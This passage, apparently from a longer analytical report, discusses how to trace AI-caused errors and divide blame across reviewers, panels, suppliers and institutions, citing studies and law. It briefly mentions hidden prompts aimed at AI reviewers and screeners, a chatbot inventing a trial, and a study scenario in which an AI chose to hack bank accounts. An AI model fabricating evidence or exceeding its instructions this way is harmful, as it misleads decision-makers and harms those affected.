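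Dartmouth's *The new arms race* (2025) distinguishes falsification by job applicants, such as inventing a job title, from a "gray area" that includes hidden keywords and prompts. Some candidates argue that hidden keywords are not lies if they relate to the job. This defence is weak because an applicant who has a skill can list it where the recruiter can see it and ask about it.

A reasonable test is whether the author could show an editor the old and new wording and explain how the change helps a human reader. A clearer definition would pass, but a claim that the experiments do not support would fail, whether the author wrote it to impress a model or a person.

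An author may also choose wording that is visible and accurate but no better for human readers, only because models reward it. This is a form of gaming, but a conference can't fairly punish it, because honest authors may write the same sentences by chance or after ordinary editing. Most of the responsibility therefore lies with the institution that lets such a model influence decisions. It should measure how much the model's assessments change when only the wording does, and limit their influence accordingly. AAAI did not let its AI give scores, which removed the most obvious target, but different wording could still produce a milder list of weaknesses.

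The institution cannot make this measurement when the model is private, so it depends on the reviewer to check that the paper's contents justify the praise.

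## How should an error be traced and responsibility divided?

When nobody makes that check and a false judgement affects a decision, an investigator has to work backwards from the result. It is better to start with the mistake than with who used AI. Starting with who used AI would miss mistakes people made unaided and make those who disclosed their AI use the first suspects.

### A tracing procedure

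Take an invented case. A research foundation's five-member panel votes 5 to 0 to reject a grant application. The rejection letter cites an earlier trial in which the applicant's method failed, and the applicant replies that no such trial exists. An investigator could take four steps:

1. Identify the false or unjustified judgement as narrowly as possible. Here it is the claim about the trial. A judgement can also be unjustified without being false, for example if a member gave a low score and can offer no reason for it.
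2. Find every route by which it entered. The investigator reads each member's assessment, any official AI output, the meeting notes and the application itself, and asks everyone who repeated the claim where they got it.
3. Ask whether the outcome would have been different without it.
4. Ask who could have caught it and who should have. Whether someone could depends on their time, skill and access to the evidence. Whether they should depends on their role.

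Suppose the second step shows that three members asked the same chatbot whether to fund the application and copied its verdict, which rested on the invented trial. The other two members read the application themselves and had different objections. An investigator who stopped at the first member to mention the trial would blame that person alone, and might treat the other two copied verdicts as independent confirmation.

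### How much did each contribution matter?

The third step is difficult when a decision has more causes than it needed. Thompson's test can show that each of several redundant votes was a cause, but not how much each one mattered. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a number for this, the *degree of responsibility*:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + *k*).

A contribution that was a cause scores 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing that contribution would change the outcome. Anything that was not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one voter could decide the result, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the winner's six voters scores 1.

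If the foundation's five members had all voted independently, two of them would have had to switch before another member's vote could decide the result, so each would score 1/3 for responsibility.

The chatbot's output scores higher. If it had been favourable, the three members who copied it would have voted to fund the application, and the panel would have approved it 3 to 2. No other change was necessary, so *k* is 0 and the output scores 1. If only two members had copied it, the panel would still have rejected the application 3 to 2 after a favourable output. One more vote would have had to change, so *k* would be 1 and the output would score 1/2.

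With three copiers, a copier's own vote also scores 1/2, because it would decide the result after one other change. If the chatbot's output were different, the other two copiers would switch and the rest of the panel would be split 2–2. This assumes that the copier could have voted against the chatbot's advice. As *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) explains, the score can depend on which alternatives the analysis allows. If an investigator assumed that the copiers would have followed the chatbot whatever it produced, no copier's vote could change the result by itself, and each would score 0. An investigator should reject that assumption, because it excuses people for failing to think.

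The scores measure causation and are not shares of a total. Five independent votes at 1/3 each add up to more than 1, so the foundation could not use the scores to divide a compensation payment.

Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately from responsibility. A person's *degree of blame* is their degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they considered possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows who. The one with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but if each marksman thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any rifle, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. The calculation can also use what a person should have known instead of what they believed. A doctor who had no idea that a drug was dangerous has no blame based on what they believed, but may have a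 lot based on what they should have known if the danger was well documented.

Even this score does not measure moral blame, because it leaves out people's intentions and what else they could have done. The chatbot's output scores 1, but the three members could have opened the application and read it.

An investigator also needs to know about the copying to calculate the right scores. One who believed that all five votes were independent would give each member a score of 1/3, leave out the chatbot, and conclude that nothing had been decisive on its own.

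### Does blame fall on the nearest person?

The fourth step, deciding who should have caught the error, can easily go wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technological system. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But a valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. The operators did make the accident worse, but Elish argues that the focus on them hid the role of the designers, managers and regulators who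 had shaped what they could see and do.

The idea fits some people in a mixed decision process better than others.

The intern who secretly used ChatGPT in Judge Neals's chambers is responsible for the bad research. The intern chose a banned tool and passed on its output, and could have done otherwise. But chambers, not interns, control whether a draft can reach the public docket without review. Blaming the intern for the published ruling too would create a moral crumple zone, where a person is blamed for a failure they had little control over.

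The judge who signs a ruling is accountable for it, even if they knew nothing about the chatbot. This is because a judge has the authority to decide who works on the ruling, what they must check and when it goes out.

The overloaded reviewer is the hardest case. A conference may require someone to review six papers in a few weeks, a workload they have little control over. They can still keep a promise not to use AI, so the workload makes a breach less blameworthy but doesn't excuse it. Another reviewer may break no rule but miss a false statement in an official AI review because the conference left them 20 minutes to check it. That reviewer is much closer to Elish's operators, and most of the responsibility belongs to the organisers, who designed the check without allowing enough time for it.

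### How people assign blame when AI is involved

Experiments support part of Elish's account. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants. In each, a two-member team at a bank made a mistake with a loan, and nothing indicated which member was at fault. Participants held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. This held even when they imagined themselves as the human. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to people seeing AI as less autonomous.

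A recruiter who followed a chatbot's advice may gain little by blaming it. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that participants shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI, but punished the person who followed the advice no less when the adviser was human.

People blame an AI more when it made the harmful choice. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described an AI system that hacked bank accounts for a user. When the user had told it to hack, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen hacking, they rated the user's blame at 50 and the AI's at 74. Adding the system's developer to the story made participants see the user as less of a cause, but it did not reduce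 how much they saw the AI as a cause.

Intuitions about blame could mislead an institution. People may blame a reviewer who asks a chatbot for a harsh review more than one who asks for any review and happens to get a harsh one, because the first reviewer chose the harshness. But the second reviewer delegated more of the judgement to the chatbot.

Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, gave 300 adults aged 18 to 35 a story about a legal decision that went wrong. Ratings of the human reviewer's responsibility fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale as the AI's role grew from finding documents to doing most of the analysis. The human's authority and chances to intervene shrank at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. It does suggest that people will excuse someone they know had little control, but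 at Three Mile Island the public did not at first know what the operators couldn't see.

A court cannot assign legal fault to an AI system, so any blame people would place on it has to fall on other parties. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault for harms involving generative AI. Of those who passed the attention checks, 36% gave some fault to the AI system in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked the jurors to divide the fault again.

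When the AI was removed from the list of parties to blame, the victim or user ended up with a larger share in 73% of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI. Their shares would have stayed the same if the company that deployed the AI had absorbed the AI's whole share. Some jurors may have scaled up everyone's share, but in 27% of the verdicts the increase was larger than scaling would produce. One juror first gave the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, the juror raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, but lowered the company's to 30%, even though the company had deployed the AI.

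A student or job applicant should not have to argue about how much of the fault for an error belongs to a machine. An institution can prevent this for an official AI judgement by accepting responsibility in advance for the system's share of the fault.

### The risk of overriding AI

People also judge someone more harshly if they disagreed with an AI that turned out to be right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in malpractice cases, including one in which a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain.

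| What jurors learned about AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 56% |
| AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

A follow-up with 282 mock jurors suggests that the order of work matters. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% thought a radiologist who read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's warning, had failed in their duty. This fell to 53% when the radiologist read the scan both before and after the warning. The radiologist missed the bleeding in both cases.

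Following AI advice does not always protect a doctor. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of American and German adults and German physicians about a cancer patient harmed by treatment. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it. When it had recommended an unusual dose, accepting or rejecting the advice made no meaningful difference to how reasonable they thought the decision was. The answers date from 2023 and 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

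These studies suggest that people who override AI take a personal risk. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," says Grayson Baird, who worked on the radiology experiments. In a mixed process, that risk comes mostly from the official AI, because it leaves a record. An area chair who overrules the official AI review can expect questions if the AI was right, but nobody will know that a reviewer ignored a private chatbot. This gives the area chair a reason to defer to the AI, which makes human review a weaker check.

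An institution could reduce this pressure by recording people's judgements before they see the AI's and by publishing the system's error rates. It should also ask whether a person had good reasons for disagreeing at the time, not just whether the AI was right. The experiments cannot show how people would blame someone who used AI secretly, because participants knew about the AI from the start.

### Is owning a judgement enough?

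Judgement ownership is a standard for people who relied on a model. In peer review, Ye would apply it to points such as the assessment of novelty, the main weaknesses and the final recommendation. It applies equally to official and private AI, and it exposes some failures without an investigation. For example, the foundation's three copiers would fail as soon as someone asked them to describe the trial.

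People can sincerely endorse a mistake. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports experiments in which an AI system wrongly classified some patients as especially sensitive to a treatment. Physicians then saw results showing that the classification made no difference to recovery. Most still rated the treatment as more effective for the "sensitive" patients, even in an experiment where it did not work for anyone. Such a physician could explain and defend the decision in good faith, so a test of ownership should include contrary evidence. Someone who owns a judgement should be able to say what evidence would change their mind, and to change it when that evidence appears.

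Ownership also doesn't make reviewers' judgements independent. If three reviewers each own an objection that they all took from one model, it still counts as only one discovery. Ownership doesn't protect confidentiality either, since a reviewer can own every word of a review after uploading a confidential paper to a chatbot against the author's wishes. Ye accepts that rules on AI use remain useful for setting boundaries. Ownership is best treated as an extra requirement, alongside those rules and a record of shared sources.

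### Who owes what

The table proposes a division of duties for a mixed process.

| Party | Before the decision | After an error |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | Test official AI, set clear rules, allow time for checks and keep records | Explain and correct the decision, and look for other cases with the same cause |
| Supplier | Describe the system's intended uses and known limits, and announce changes | Identify the version involved and help to find affected cases |
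| Individual user | Follow the rules, check whatever they adopt and disclose AI use that matters | Say where the judgement came from, and withdraw it if it is wrong |
| Final decider | Check the reasons that carry the decision, and ask whether assessments that agree share a source | Give reasons, and reopen the decision or refer it to someone who can |
| Manipulator | Leave the process alone | Reveal what they did, and accept a penalty even if the attempt failed |

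A supplier can have these duties only if it knows what its product is for. A company that sells a general chatbot can warn against using it to choose employees, but it cannot help a foundation it has never heard of find affected applications. The user and the institution therefore have to do more of the work when the AI is private.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a new law on automated decisions, follows a similar pattern. It requires developers to tell the organisations using their systems about intended uses, known limits and important updates. Developers and organisations must both keep records for at least three years. If a covered system contributes to an adverse decision, the organisation has 30 days to describe the system's role to the person affected. A general chatbot may fall outside the law if nobody marketed or intended it for such decisions and its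 terms of use prohibit that use.

The law firm Davis Polk (2026) explains that, when someone sues under the state's discrimination laws, the law also requires courts to divide liability between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. The developer is liable for harm from its system when the deployer uses it as intended, and the deployer is liable for harm from other uses. Neither can use a contract to shift its liability to the other.

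Making each company pay only for its own share of the fault is fair between the companies but can be hard on the victim. Suppose an applicant loses $100,000, and a court finds the supplier 40% at fault and the employer 60%. If the supplier is bankrupt, the applicant recovers only $60,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the applicant could collect the full amount from the employer, which would then have to pursue the supplier. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow exception of this kind for people and companies that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care.

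Their proposal suits a mixed process, where it may be impossible to identify everyone at fault. The drawback is that an employer might pay for another party's mistake. That objection has little force for explanations and corrections. The institution should give the affected person a full answer straight away, and argue with its supplier and staff afterwards about each one's share of the responsibility.

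### Should co-authors lose their papers?

ICML rejected 497 papers because reviewers had broken its rules, which also penalised people who had broken none. One argument for this is that conferences depend on authors to review, so a paper is considered partly in exchange for someone's reviewing work. *Which Coauthor Should I Nominate in My 99 ICLR Submissions?* (2025) analyses an ICLR 2026 policy of rejecting a paper if the reviewer nominated for it behaves irresponsibly. Authors who can choose the reviewer they nominate can at least choose someone reliable.

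ICML had a further reason in some cases, because authors who required an AI ban for reviews of their own paper had to accept the same ban when reviewing. If one of them then used AI to review, they denied others a protection that their own paper had received.

But co-authors who choose a colleague as reviewer normally can't check whether that person is keeping to the rules, because reviews are confidential. They can mainly decide how to spread the risk. Suppose each potential reviewer has a 2% chance of a breach, and a researcher has five papers. If the researcher nominates one person for all five, there is a 2% chance of losing them all. Nominating five different people raises the chance of losing at least one paper to nearly 10%, but leaves almost no chance of losing all five. The expected loss is a tenth of a paper either way, and neither choice makes anyone review more carefully.

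Rejection is also too severe for most bad reviewing. *Position* (2026), which argues for a system of reviewer credits, points out that organisers can reasonably use rejection only for extreme violations they can verify. CVPR 2025, a large computer vision conference, rejected just 19 papers under such a policy. Careless reviews below that threshold go unpunished, which *Position* compares to a legal system with felonies but no lesser offences.

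Co-authors should therefore keep their paper unless they knew about the breach or helped with it. The conference could temporarily bar the reviewer from submitting and require the other authors to supply a replacement reviewer by a deadline, rejecting the paper only if they refuse. This would deter breaches less than immediate rejection, and replacement reviews take time. But it preserves the exchange of reviews for submissions that the conference depends on, and it directs the penalty at the person who broke the promise. Hidden instructions to AI reviewers are a different case, because the paper itself is used to cheat.

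### When is a fresh decision due?

Punishing a reviewer or recruiter does not repair the decision, so the affected person should get a new one if a specific false or unjustified judgement could reasonably have changed the result. It would be unfair to make that person prove that it did, because the institution holds most of the evidence. But the error should be specific, because otherwise any disappointed applicant could demand a new decision on the suspicion that somebody used AI.

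The foundation's applicant clearly qualifies for a new vote, since three of the five votes relied on the invented trial. If only one member had copied the chatbot, four independent rejections would remain, and the foundation should correct its letter but would not normally need to vote again unless that member had persuaded the others during the discussion. If missing records make this impossible to settle, the applicant should get the benefit of the doubt, because otherwise an institution could protect its decisions by keeping poor records.

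A process can be defective even when nobody can point to an error in the result. A litigant is entitled to a judge's own decision, so if the judge let a chatbot choose the winner, the ruling should not stand just because the chatbot chose well. If one of a conference paper's four reviews was delegated to an AI, replacing that review may be enough.

People new to the case should reconsider it without seeing the earlier verdict, because the physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* mostly failed to abandon a wrong classification once they had seen it. Colorado's law partly addresses this by defining "meaningful human review" as review by a trained person who can override the decision, considers the primary evidence and does not default to the system's output. But that person need not be new to the case, and employers have to offer the review only where it is "commercially reasonable". A company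 with 10,000 rejected applicants may well argue that offering them all a review is not commercially reasonable.

A fresh decision can also come too late, after the job has gone to someone else or the conference has ended. The institution could then offer a place in the next round, or compensation if the loss is serious, but it should avoid taking the place away from another applicant who did nothing wrong. The foundation should search its other rejections for the same nonexistent trial, since the three members may have asked the chatbot about those applications too.
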